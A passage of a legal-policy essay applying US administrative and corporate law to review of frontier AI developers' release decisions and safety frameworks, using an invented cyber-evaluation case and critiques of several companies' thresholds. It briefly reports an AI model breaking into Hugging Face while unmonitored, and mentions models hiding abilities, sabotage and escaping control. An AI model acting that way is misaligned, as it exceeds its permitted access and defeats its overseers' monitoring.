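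The dissent in the same case gives Bazelon's worry some support. Judge Malcolm Wilkey found the evidence too speculative, and noted that every other government department that commented on the EPA's earlier health papers had criticised them. Average lead levels in Americans' blood fell by more than a third between 1976 and 1980, as the use of leaded gasoline declined. But a strict review of procedure could also have overturned the rule. The EPA had published its final health paper on the same day as the rule, with no formal period for comment, and Bazelon wrote that he would ordinarily have sent such a confusing record back.

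A regulator of AI developers can hire people who know how to test models, which a court cannot easily do. Bazelon's objection is therefore weaker against an agency with its own evaluators than against an attorney general's office staffed mainly by lawyers.

### Vermont Yankee

Bazelon soon applied his view to an Atomic Energy Commission rule about the environmental effects of nuclear waste. The Commission had made the rule after a hearing at which opponents could not cross-examine witnesses or demand documents. Bazelon's court found these procedures inadequate, so it overturned the part of the rule on storing and reprocessing waste. In *Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power Corp. v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, Justice William Rehnquist (1978) wrote for a unanimous Supreme Court that judges may almost never require more procedure from an agency than Congress has required.

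Rehnquist reasoned that if judges could require whatever procedure seemed best to them, agencies could not predict what would satisfy a court and would hold something like a trial before every rule. Judges would also be criticising the choice of procedure with hindsight, and more procedure does not automatically produce better evidence. In a companion case, the lower court had sent back a permit for two reactors partly because an expert committee's report mentioned "other problems" without explaining them, although earlier public reports had explained them. He wrote that undoing seven years of work for this reason "borders on the Kafkaesque".

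A D.C. Bar lecture describes the decision as a veto of Bazelon's approach. The decision left Leventhal's approach in place, because Rehnquist sent the case back for the lower court to decide whether the evidence supported the rule.

Rehnquist could tell judges to leave procedure alone because Congress had already required agencies, at a minimum, to publish a proposal, take comments and explain the result. AI developers have no equivalent duties. SB 53 does not require a developer to invite comments on its framework or record what its safety committee knew when it approved a release. A legislature that wanted a regulator to review reasons would have to add such duties, or the regulator might have very little to review.

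### Airbags

The leading case on what counts as an adequate explanation concerns a car safety rule. In 1977 the Transportation Department required all new cars to have "passive restraints" by model year 1984, meaning devices that protect people without any action on their part. Manufacturers could choose airbags or automatic seatbelts. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) expected airbags in 60% of new cars, and in 1980 it estimated that the rule would save 9,000 lives a year.

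By 1981 manufacturers planned to put automatic belts in about 99% of new cars, and most of these belts were easy to detach permanently. NHTSA concluded that it could no longer rely on the rule to increase belt use and that the benefits did not justify a cost of about $1 billion. It withdrew the rule, and insurers sued.

Justice Byron White (1983), in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc. v. State Farm*, held that the withdrawal was arbitrary. He wrote that a court must not substitute its judgment for the agency's, but that the agency must show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". An agency normally fails this test if:

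- it relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider
- it entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem
- its explanation runs counter to the evidence it had
- its explanation is so implausible that neither a difference of view nor expertise could account for it

The government had argued that an agency needed only to meet the minimum standard of rationality that due process requires of a statute. White rejected this argument in a footnote.

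NHTSA failed mainly on the second ground. If people would detach the belts, the obvious alternative was to require airbags, which the agency still believed to be effective. Lawyers gave the court what may have been good reasons not to require them, such as the difficulty of fitting airbags in small cars. But "not one sentence" of the agency's statement had discussed an airbags-only rule, and White refused to accept reasons supplied after the decision. He did not, however, order NHTSA to require airbags.

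All nine justices agreed about the airbags but split five to four over the detachable belts. Surveys had found that drivers of one Volkswagen model wore automatic belts 84% of the time and manual ones 34%. NHTSA discounted the surveys because those cars would not start with the belt undone and because their buyers were not typical. White accepted that as a matter for the agency's expertise. But he faulted NHTSA for not considering that an automatic belt, once reattached, keeps working until someone detaches it again, so people who wear belts only occasionally might end up wearing them much more often.

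Rehnquist, dissenting in part, thought the agency had explained itself well enough, because it had predicted that belt use would rise too little to justify the cost. He added that a newly elected administration may reasonably weigh the same evidence differently. He has a point about the belts. White came close to making an argument for the agency's critics and then blaming the agency for not having answered it, and a resourceful reviewer can do that to almost any decision.

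The court had asked only for better reasons, but its ruling helped change the outcome. The Transportation Department issued a new passive restraint rule in 1984, and Congress later made airbags compulsory.

### The frontiers of science

Eighteen days before the airbag decision, the Supreme Court ruled on a later version of the nuclear waste rule. The rule required licensing boards to assume that nothing would escape from a permanent waste store once it was sealed. No such store existed, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had taken over from the Atomic Energy Commission, admitted that water might get in.

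Justice Sandra Day O'Connor (1983) upheld the assumption for a unanimous Court in *Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, for three reasons. The assumption had a narrow purpose, because other programmes would choose the storage method and the site. It was also one figure in a table that was cautious elsewhere, for example in assuming that all the radioactive gases would escape before the store was sealed. Finally, the Commission was making predictions "at the frontiers of science", where a court must generally be "at its most deferential".

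That last reason, read broadly, would excuse almost any decision about frontier AI. But the Commission had set out what could go wrong, including earthquake faults, a meteor strike and people digging into the store, and its staff had modelled the consequences of a leak. The Commission had also considered including the uncertainty in the table and explained why it would not. NHTSA faced an easier question and did not discuss it. Under these cases, an agency may give a debatable answer to a hard question as long as it openly addresses the question.

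Developers have a weaker claim to this deference. The Commission was a public body with a legal duty to protect health and safety, and it did not profit from the plants it licensed, whereas a developer earns money from the model whose safety it is judging. Deference can also leave mistakes undiscovered for a long time. The United States still has no permanent storage site for waste from its power plants, so more than forty years later nobody has been able to test the Commission's prediction.

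### A duty only to look

Environmental impact law requires agencies to give reasons for a decision but sets no standard for the result. Under the National Environmental Policy Act, a federal agency must publish a detailed statement of a major project's environmental effects and the alternatives to it before going ahead.

In the 1980s the Forest Service decided to allow a ski resort with 16 lifts and room for 8,200 skiers in Washington State's Methow Valley. The state's game department warned that the valley's deer herd could shrink by more than half, while the Forest Service estimated 15%. The agency's study listed ways to protect the deer, but most depended on local governments. An appeals court held that the Forest Service needed a complete plan for limiting the damage before it could approve the resort.

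In 1989, the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council*. It held that the Act "does not mandate particular results", and that an agency that has properly identified and evaluated the damage may decide that other values matter more. The Court said that the Forest Service could have approved the resort even if the entire herd would be lost. It still thought the procedure worthwhile, because officials who have to study the harm are less likely to overlook it, and publication gives the public and other authorities a chance to respond.

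SB 53's transparency reports rest on the same idea. A developer could report accurately that its model poses a serious risk, release it anyway, and still comply with the reporting duty.

Courts can also turn a purely procedural duty into a stronger one. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) concerned an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah. The D.C. Circuit found that the environmental statement, at about 3,600 pages, had not properly examined the effects of more drilling at one end of the route and more refining at the other. Axios' *Supreme Court narrows key environmental law's scope in 8-0 ruling* (2025) reports that the Supreme Court overturned that decision and said agencies were owed "substantial judicial deference". The three liberal justices agreed with the result on the narrower ground that the regulator had no authority to consider those harms.

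Justice Brett Kavanaugh's majority opinion complained that project opponents had turned a "modest procedural requirement" into "a blunt and haphazard tool", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Kavanaugh Urges NEPA Course Correction. Courts Should Listen*. The Cato Institute's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* blames certain lower courts and notes that the Supreme Court has never ruled for a challenger under the Act. Cato is usually hostile to regulation, but the mechanism it describes is real. A statement could always have covered one more effect, and each demand for more analysis takes time. An AI model may be out of date within a year, so a reviewer who could keep asking for more analysis would have something close to a veto.

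### Company directors

Courts also review corporate decisions, and many of the leading cases come from Delaware, where Anthropic and OpenAI are incorporated. Under the business judgment rule, a Delaware court presumes that directors acted on an informed basis, in good faith and in the company's interest. The court examines how they made the decision and almost never whether it was right.

In *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000), shareholders sued over the roughly $140 million severance package Disney gave its president, Michael Ovitz, when it dismissed him after about fourteen months. They complained that the board had approved his contract without working out what it would cost to dismiss him. The board's pay expert later said he wished he had done the calculation. The Delaware Supreme Court held that the complaint was too weak as written, because directors may rely in good faith on a qualified expert.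 It wrote that courts do not ask whether a board's decision was reasonable, and that "irrationality is the outer limit" of the business judgment rule.

White would probably have been less forgiving. The cost of dismissal was an important aspect of the contract, and a federal agency that had failed to consider it would probably have had its decision overturned. Delaware courts are more lenient because shareholders choose to invest and can replace the board, and because directors who feared being second-guessed would take too few risks. People exposed to a cyberattack have made no such choice, and a regulator might well want an AI developer to take fewer risks.

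Delaware law is stricter about whether directors pay attention to safety at all. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a shareholder sued the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream company, after a listeria outbreak that killed three people. According to the complaint, the board had no committee responsible for food safety and no regular process for managers to report on it, and warnings that reached managers did not reach the directors. The directors answered that the company followed government food rules and had safety manuals. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed because directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system for monitoring the company's most critical risks, and food safety is one of those risks for a company that sells only ice cream.

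Preventing catastrophic misuse is arguably as central to a frontier AI developer as food safety was to the ice cream maker in *Marchand*. A safety framework that never brings test results to the board might not protect directors from liability, even if staff followed it. But under *Marchand*, courts ask only whether a monitoring system exists and whether the directors use it. Shareholders bring these suits on the company's behalf to recover its losses, so the public's losses count only as far as they cost the company money.

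### The invented example on four grounds

In the invented case, the model solved 28 of 50 cyber tasks with one attempt at each, two short of the threshold for extra safeguards. With five attempts at each, it would have solved 36. Suppose a new statute lets a regulator review the release decision for arbitrariness, using White's four grounds.

The regulator might find minutes showing that the committee wanted to launch before a competitor. Whether that was an improper factor depends on the statute. NHTSA's statute required it to consider safety data and whether a standard was reasonable and practicable, and the legislative committee reports on the statute put safety first. If the AI statute made risk the only relevant factor, the competitor's launch would be irrelevant and the decision would fail. Under a cost-benefit test like the FRONTIER Act's, the developer could argue that an earlier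 release was a benefit. The facts as given mention no such motive, so the regulator can't yet rely on this ground.

Failure to consider an important aspect of the problem is a much stronger ground, because the number of attempts determined which side of the threshold the model fell on. White did not require agencies to examine every conceivable alternative, but NHTSA had to consider airbags because they were already part of the rule it was withdrawing. Similarly, every test has to allow some number of attempts, so the developer cannot dismiss the choice of number as a remote question. If nothing in the file explains why staff chose the number they did, the decision is arbitrary. If the file contains a reason, even a poor one, the regulator has to rely on the remaining grounds.

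Whether the explanation runs counter to the evidence depends on what the committee knew. If staff had already run the test with five attempts, the committee could not honestly write that the model was unable to solve 30 tasks. If nobody had, the regulator should not hold the figure of 36 against the committee, because Rehnquist insisted in *Vermont Yankee* that a decision be judged by the information available when it was made. The regulator could still ask why nobody had run the test. White wrote that an agency which acts on uncertain evidence should generally explain why it did not look for more, and here that would have taken only 200 further attempts.

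The score of 28 was also weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose the model always solves 20 of the tasks, never solves 14, and has a 50% chance of solving each of the other 16 on any attempt. On average it would solve 28 tasks with one attempt each and 35.5 with five, which fits the results. Its chance of solving at least 30 with one attempt each, and so triggering the safeguards, would be the chance of at least 10 heads in 16 coin tosses, or about 23%. A committee that described 28 as a clear pass would therefore have claimed more than its evidence supported.

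Implausibility is the remaining ground and the hardest to prove. A competent tester might defend a single attempt by arguing that a failed attack alerts the defenders, so a real attacker gets only one try. That argument is sensible for tasks that imitate breaking into a guarded network, but it makes no sense for tasks such as searching a downloaded program for flaws, where an attacker can try a thousand times without anyone noticing. To judge whether the argument applies, the regulator would have to know what the 50 tasks were and understand roughly how such attacks work, the kind of background Leventhal expected judges to acquire.

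The regulator could put these questions to the developer, and could ask about the threshold in the same way:

| Question | An answer that would satisfy the regulator | An answer that would not |
|---|---|---|
| What did the committee weigh besides the risk? | Only matters that the statute allows | A competitor's launch date, if the statute makes only risk relevant |
| Why did staff allow one attempt per task? | In these tasks, a failed attack would alert the defenders | Nobody considered the number |
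| What did other test runs find? | Repeated runs also stayed below 30 | Staff left a run with 36 solved out of the committee's papers |
| Would a competent outside tester defend the method? | Yes, because it matches how attackers would work on these tasks | Only if attackers could never retry, which is untrue of these tasks |
| Why is the threshold 30? | Evidence links that score to real attacks, with a margin for error | 30 seemed a reasonable number |

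On these facts alone, the decision fails review if the file contains nothing about the number of attempts. The regulator could then send the decision back to the developer but could not order the safeguards. The developer might repeat the test with five attempts and add the safeguards, or it might give a good reason for using one attempt and change nothing.

The model remains on sale while the decision is reconsidered. A federal court usually cancels an unlawful rule while the agency reconsiders it, but sometimes leaves the rule in force. A statute for AI would have to specify which approach applies to a model that people are already using. If the developer has published the weights, sending the decision back achieves very little, so the review would have to come before release.

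### Where the method fails

White's rule against reasons invented later is easy to enforce when an agency publishes its explanation with its decision. A developer usually keeps its explanation in its own files. If a regulator asks in March why staff allowed one attempt in January, the developer may respond with an excellent explanation written only after the regulator asked. The statute would have to require the people who made the decision to write a dated statement of their reasons before release. SB 53's transparency report comes out at the right time, but the developer only has to summarise its assessments.

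Even reasons recorded when a decision is made can be false. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected the government's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census. The Commerce Secretary said the question would help enforce the Voting Rights Act, but the evidence suggested that he had decided first and looked for a reason afterwards. The challengers could prove this partly because a judge had ordered the government to produce material outside the official record. If a developer did the same, a regulator that saw only its final memo would miss it. Polished writing is also weaker evidence of careful thought than it used to be, because a language model can draft a fluent defence of whatever the developer decides in seconds.

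Reviewers may also drift into making the decision themselves, as the first three judges in *Ethyl* did. One safeguard is to ask whether the developer could keep its decision by explaining it better. Rehnquist noted that NHTSA could still withdraw the whole rule if it gave a rational explanation. If a regulator would reject every possible reason for allowing only one attempt, it has in effect set a minimum number of attempts. That may be a good rule, but the regulator should adopt it openly, with authority to do so, and apply it to every developer.

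The most serious weakness is that no American statute lists the factors a developer must consider before releasing a model. A regulator therefore has no firm basis for calling a factor irrelevant, and it has to decide for itself which aspects of the problem are important. It could use the aims in the developer's own framework, but then the developer could narrow the review by stating narrower aims.

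Legislators could supply a short list of factors, such as the likelihood and severity of harm, how persistently an attacker would try, how uncertain the tests are, and what the safeguards cost. They would need to draft it carefully, because federal judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute after *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024). They would also have to say whether a developer may consider its competitors. Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks both allow for the argument that similar models are already available. Without a statutory list, a reviewer could not say whether that is a good reason to release a dangerous model or an irrelevant one.

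## When a framework is followed and still arbitrary

Reviewing a developer's reasons makes sense only if the developer can follow every announced step and still decide arbitrarily. Some decisions don't allow for this. A fair lottery, for example, can't pick the wrong winner, because the draw alone determines who should win. If releasing an AI model were like a lottery, a developer that followed its safety framework would have done everything a reviewer could ask.

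### Lotteries and trials

The philosopher John Rawls explained the difference in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Under what he called pure procedural justice, there is no separate standard for the right result, so any result of a fair procedure is fair, provided people actually followed it. In his example, if gamblers freely enter a series of fair bets and nobody cheats, the final division of the money is fair, however lopsided.

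Under imperfect procedural justice, a standard independent of the procedure determines the right result, and the procedure can fail to reach it. Rawls's example was a criminal trial, which should convict a defendant only if he committed the crime. A court can follow every rule and still convict an innocent man.

Whether a model can help someone build a weapon depends on the model, its safeguards and the people using it. A committee's vote to approve the release changes none of these, so a developer can follow its framework exactly and still release a dangerous model.

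One part of the question, how much risk a society should accept in return for better medicine or cheaper software, does look more like the lottery. Science cannot settle it, and a legislature that decides it by an open vote has some claim to be right because of how it decided. A developer's safety committee has a much weaker claim. Unlike Rawls's gamblers, who chose to play, the people a cyberattack would harm never agreed to the developer's framework and have no vote on its committee.

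The comparison with a lottery also explains why some breaches matter less than others. Breaking any of a lottery's rules makes it unfair, but a company may depart from a safety test's procedure without causing harm, as Anthropic said of its late evaluations in 2024. Following a framework is evidence of safety only if the framework is good at detecting danger.

A reviewer can judge a safety framework by how well it separates dangerous models from safe ones, without knowing how dangerous any particular model is. A developer could object that nobody can measure catastrophic risk in advance, so a reasonable procedure is the only standard left. But a jury cannot look up whether the defendant committed the crime either, and a conviction does not make him guilty. Lawyers still judge trial procedures by how well they separate the guilty from the innocent.

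Suppose that 10 of every 100 models are dangerous. A developer that decides which models to release by tossing a coin releases about 50 of them, including about 5 dangerous ones, so the dangerous share is still about 10%. Another developer uses a test that stops 9 of the 10 dangerous models and 9 of the 90 safe ones. It releases 82 models, of which one, or about 1.2%, is dangerous. Both developers may follow their procedures perfectly, but the coin toss is arbitrary because its result has no connection with whether a model is dangerous.

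Nobody knows these rates for real tests, but testers can get some idea of them. For example, they can train a model to hide an ability they know it has, then check whether the test detects it.

A reviewer cannot tell from one outcome whether a decision was arbitrary, because even the better test lets one dangerous model through and most of the coin-tosser's models are safe. The reviewer has to examine the link between the procedure and the danger, and can do that before anything goes wrong.

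### Proof that a developer applied its rule

Computer scientists have taken procedural checks about as far as they can go. In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Joshua Kroll, Joanna Huey and colleagues considered how an organisation could prove that it had made automated decisions properly without publishing its software. They called their goal procedural regularity, which roughly means that the organisation fixed its rule before it saw the cases and applied the same rule to everyone.

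One of their tools is a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. The developer runs the text of its rule and a long random number through a function that produces a short string of characters. It publishes the string and keeps the rule secret. Nobody can work out the rule from the string, and the developer cannot later produce a different rule that matches it.

Kroll and colleagues combine this with a zero-knowledge proof, which lets an outsider check that a statement is true without learning anything else. Here, the proof would show that the sealed rule, applied to a sealed set of test results, gives the decision the developer announced.

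A developer may want to keep its test tasks and exact thresholds secret so that attackers cannot learn from them. With a cryptographic commitment, it could still prove that it had not raised a threshold from 30 tasks to 40 after seeing a score of 36. It could also prove which version of a rule it had applied on the day of a release.

But the proof would work just as well for a threshold of 49 tasks out of 50, or for an arbitrary rule such as releasing every model finished on a Tuesday. It also starts from the score that staff entered, so it cannot show that they tried hard to draw out the model's abilities. Kroll and colleagues recognised that regularity is not enough to make a rule fair. Their tools can prove other properties of a rule, but only after someone has chosen the property and defined it exactly. For a safety framework, the property would be that the rule keeps risk acceptable,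 and nobody has defined that exactly.

The method also needs a rule that a computer can run. A developer could not seal OpenAI's "holistic judgment" about thresholds in advance and execute it later. A commitment also would not have settled the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, because everyone could already read the rule and they disagreed about what it meant.

### What twelve frameworks commit to

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) measures how much the published frameworks commit companies to do. It scores twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. For each of the 780 scores, it gives the supporting passages, the reasoning and a suggested improvement.

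Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54%, the score a company would get if it matched the best of the twelve on every criterion.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
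| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

The top scores are highest for governance, which covers who decides, who advises and who audits, and lowest for risk analysis, which requires a company to state how much risk it will accept and how it will measure that risk. The best companies have therefore gone further in describing their procedures than in defining the results those procedures should achieve. Every company scored below 25% on defining the risk it would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. The second *International AI Safety Report* also noted the lack of quantitative thresholds.

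Stelling and colleagues scored companies on the commitments in their documents, without judging the quality of those commitments or checking whether companies kept them, so the scores do not measure safety. A company that committed to a precise but reckless level of risk could outscore a careful one that wrote little down. The researchers did the work at SaferAI, which campaigns for stronger oversight, and took their benchmark from an earlier paper led by one of them, Siméon Campos. They accept that the field's youth may explain low scores, but it does not explain the gap between 18% and 54%, since at least one AI company had already made each of the commitments behind the higher figure.

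Much of the weakness came from discretionary language. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development, and did not make clear who had the final say. Stelling and colleagues concluded that frameworks currently work better for helping companies improve their own practices than for helping outsiders hold them to account.

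Companies also tended to promise future safeguards instead of specifying them. Google DeepMind still does this in its current framework, under which the specific safeguards "may be determined when" a model reaches a threshold. The company explains that it can't always anticipate what models beyond the current frontier will need.

OpenAI's Critical level shows the risk of waiting to specify safeguards. In April 2025, OpenAI left the safeguards for that level unspecified and expected to update its Preparedness Framework before any model reached it. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was still rewriting the framework in August 2026. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level.

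A developer that postpones choosing safeguards also has to notice in time that it needs them. Constantin reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because, according to its chief scientist, it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI now requires monitoring that samples every token (a word or piece of a word) and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes, which uses about 20% more computing. A developer can evidently write a precise safeguard once it has decided it needs one.

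### Thresholds without a stated basis

The frameworks in force in 2026 contain several clauses that a company could follow exactly while still making arbitrary decisions. Anthropic's version dates from July and Google DeepMind's from April. OpenAI has two documents and designates the newer one, the Frontier Governance Framework, as its framework under California's law.

A model reaches Google DeepMind's critical level for cyberattacks if it provides "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". Uplift means help beyond what an attacker could get without generative AI. The definition does not specify how much help is sufficient, or how many deaths or how much damage would be severe. Google DeepMind's general method is to trace the main ways a model could cause severe harm and identify the minimum abilities it would need to do so, but it does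 not set out that analysis for this level, so a reader cannot tell why it chose this threshold.

A numerical threshold can still be arbitrary. OpenAI and Anthropic both set thresholds for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. One of OpenAI's tests for the Critical level is whether a model produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress, if AI is a plausible cause and the acceleration seems likely to continue. Anthropic explains that if a normal year's progress is worth a ninefold increase in computing power, a year at double the rate is worth an 81-fold increase (9 × 9), not 18-fold.

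The companies use different baselines, but a developer whose progress had tripled would probably have crossed Anthropic's twofold threshold and not OpenAI's fivefold one. Neither company explains, where it gives its figure, why the danger starts at that point. Anthropic does say that its threshold is meant to catch the start of dramatic self-improvement.

A developer that sets a threshold at 2 should be able to explain what it expects to happen at about that level and why its existing safeguards would no longer be enough, though it shouldn't have to prove that 2 is right and 2.1 is wrong. If its files contain no such explanation, it has failed to consider an important aspect of the problem, which is one of the grounds on which Justice White found the airbag decision arbitrary.

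### Tests that measure something else

Every test for catastrophic risk relies on a proxy, because nobody can give a model to terrorists to find out how much harm they would do with it. OpenAI says its routine pre-release tests "measure proxies that approximate" whether a model has reached a higher tier of risk, and it acknowledges that a high score on some of them does not prove that the model has. A proxy may still be useful, as a smoke detector is useful even though it doesn't measure fire. But the developer needs some evidence that the proxy rises with the danger, and its tests need to cover the whole danger.

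Anthropic's threshold for automated research addresses the risk of AI that could do the work of large research teams in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. For now, Anthropic tests only for AI research, partly because that field is "more tractable to assess than capabilities in other domains". Ease of testing is no reason to think the other fields are safe. Anthropic's better argument is that faster AI research could soon bring all the other dangers with it. But that argument does not cover a model that is good at designing weapons and mediocre at AI research.

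Even for AI research, Anthropic's tests have become less informative. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of this threshold, but admitted that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It had already committed to publishing a sabotage risk report for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and it did so for Opus 4.6. This was a reasonable response to a weak test, because the scrutiny did not depend on the test's result.

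OpenAI's treatment of harmful manipulation is weaker. Its Frontier Governance Framework lists manipulation as a systemic risk alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, but defines tiers only for the other three. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release may address this risk better than testing beforehand. That may be true of influence campaigns, which unfold over time and across many accounts. But staff who follow the document have no defined level at which a model would be too manipulative to release. The document is only the public summary of the framework OpenAI maintains for the EU, so the AI Office may have seen more.

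### Revision without limits

A framework needs some way to change, but a developer that can change it for any reason has made no lasting commitment. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them "in consultation with the LTBT", the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. This clause gives the Trust no veto. The Responsible Scaling Officer also approves decisions to develop and release models and makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". An officer who finds a rule inconvenient can therefore interpret it narrowly or propose replacing it.

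Google DeepMind also writes that it "may change" its approach "over time". OpenAI's legal department oversees changes to the Frontier Governance Framework, and the company publishes its reasons for material changes within 30 days. These rules concern how a company makes a change. None of the three companies names a kind of weakening it would refuse to consider. Anthropic comes closest by promising to "strive to avoid" lowering the goals in its safety roadmap just because it can't meet them, but those are public goals, not thresholds.

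Anthropic's record shows how hard it is to tell a good revision from a convenient one. In October 2024 it extended the interval between full evaluations from three months to six, and replaced a requirement for a sixfold safety buffer with more general wording. Its review had just found that it had missed the three-month deadline and that one set of its tests was not designed to establish the buffer. Anthropic had a relevant reason for each change. The short interval led to rushed tests, and the company's methods could not yet support confident predictions about the buffer. But each change loosened a rule that the company had failed to meet.

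In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, a set of protections against the theft of model weights, so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it applied the standard to a model for the first time. Anthropic explained that the main biological danger was many people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a trick that defeats the model's refusals than from theft. Because that reason is about risk, it would probably pass a review of reasons. But given the timing, a careful reviewer would still ask whether Anthropic had reconsidered the threat or had found that it could not meet the standard.

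Some revisions make a framework stricter. For example, Google DeepMind added lower thresholds in April 2026 for harm that would be significant but not severe. But Stelling and colleagues found weakened commitments in several places across the industry, and noted that unless developers list their changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell whether a developer is adapting its framework or retreating from it. A developer could limit its discretion without freezing its framework, for instance by promising never to apply a weaker rule to a model already in testing.

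### Safeguards that depend on competitors

All three companies let competitors' behaviour affect their own safeguards. OpenAI's clause is the most explicit. If another developer releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly and stay more protective than the other developer.

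Under Google DeepMind's framework, the security around a model's weights may be adequate if it matches that of "other models with similar capabilities or risk profiles". This condition is looser than OpenAI's, because matching a careless competitor would be enough.

Anthropic dropped its unconditional commitment in February 2026 and now promises to delay highly capable models in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of everyone else. The second is when it has strong evidence that all its closest competitors have contained the risk, and it has not yet matched them. If a careless competitor is close behind, Anthropic doesn't promise to delay, although it would "strongly consider" pausing. It also admits that it often won't have enough information to know which situation it is in.

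In a hypothetical case, a developer's safeguards stop 95% of attempts at misuse, and a competitor releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop 70%. Attackers can use the competitor's model, so the developer argues that lowering its own safeguards to 75% adds little risk. A third company then releases an equally capable model that stops only 40%, and the developer uses the same argument to go down to 45%. Its safeguards are still stronger than its weakest competitor's, but they now miss 55% of attempts instead of 5%. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could let the whole industry weaken its standards in this way.

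The argument is strongest for misuse, because attackers can choose the least protected model. It fails when the danger comes from the model itself. If two companies' models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping control and causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 1.99%, so the second company nearly doubles the risk. Google DeepMind's framework partly reflects this difference. It lists competitors' models as a factor in judging safeguards against misuse, but not in judging safeguards against misalignment, although its rule about matching security covers both. OpenAI's clause applies to every category the company tracks, including AI that improves itself.

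### What uncertainty excuses

Developers reply that they need discretion because they don't know what the next model will be able to do. Anthropic found that tests chosen in advance can miss new dangers or set off alarms too early, and that a fixed list of controls for future models was "overly rigid". Companies also use their discretion to be more careful. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI also gave GPT-5.3-Codex a High label as a precaution.

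Vague wording can also be more honest than a precise number. Anthropic's threshold for AI research, as worded in February 2026, referred to compressing two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the growth of AI's abilities or the productivity of researchers, and Anthropic clarified in April that it meant the growth of abilities. In July it decided that the threshold would not be crossed if AI assistance only kept progress steady when it would otherwise have halved, for example because of a chip shortage. Its reason was that this would not be runaway progress, and it admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". A company that had announced only a test score in February would have looked more rigorous while hiding this confusion.

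These replies largely justify the use of imperfect tests. When a danger cannot be measured directly, a developer acts reasonably if it uses a proxy, explains the gap and leaves a margin for error. The replies do not justify leaving out part of the danger because it is hard to test. A developer that is unsure where danger begins can reasonably set a threshold without a number, but it should still explain why it chose that threshold. Companies must also be free to revise their frameworks because of this uncertainty, but that does not justify changing a rule because the company failed to meet it.

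A developer that lowers its safeguards because a competitor has weaker ones may know exactly how dangerous its model is, so uncertainty does little to explain the clauses that allow this. The companies defend these clauses on other grounds. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It adds that this situation has not yet arisen. The argument may be right, but one company cannot test it impartially, because it benefits commercially from concluding that it should continue. Anthropic's own policy proposes a remedy that goes well beyond checking procedure. It recommends that third parties govern all frontier developers, require them to argue that their systems are safe, and "determine which such arguments are adequate".

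## What a regulator owes the developer it reviews

A regulator that decides which safety arguments are adequate needs the power to act when one is inadequate, usually by holding back the model. The due process clauses restrict the regulator but not the developer, which can expect fair notice of the standard, an unbiased official to apply it and a chance to answer the case against its model. A court can then check the regulator's reasons.

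These rights protect only what the developer is already entitled to. No federal law requires a licence to release a model, so an order blocking a release takes away a freedom the developer has. A licensing law could change that, because the Supreme Court held in *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972) that a person has a property interest in a government benefit only with a "legitimate claim of entitlement" to it. If a statute required the regulator to license every model that met stated criteria, a developer whose model met them would have such a claim. The claim would be much weaker if the regulator could refuse for any reason. A vague licensing law can therefore weaken the developer's right to a hearing as well as the standard the regulator must apply.

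### Fair notice

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) polices indecency on American television. It generally permitted a single swear word until 2004, when it announced that even one could be indecent. It then found that two Fox broadcasts from 2002 and 2003 had broken the new rule, and it fined ABC stations about $1.24 million for roughly seven seconds of nudity in a 2003 episode of a police drama.

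In *FCC v. Fox* (2012), the Supreme Court set aside the FCC's decisions against the broadcasters, without dissent, because they had no fair notice of the new policy. Justice Kennedy wrote that people need to know what the law demands so that they can comply, and that precise rules keep officials from enforcing the law arbitrarily. The Court did not decide whether the new policy was too vague, and it left the FCC free to change it.

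Penalising the developer in the invented case for giving its model one attempt per task would conflict with *Fox*, because no rule had covered the number of attempts. An AI regulator could still require five attempts from then on.

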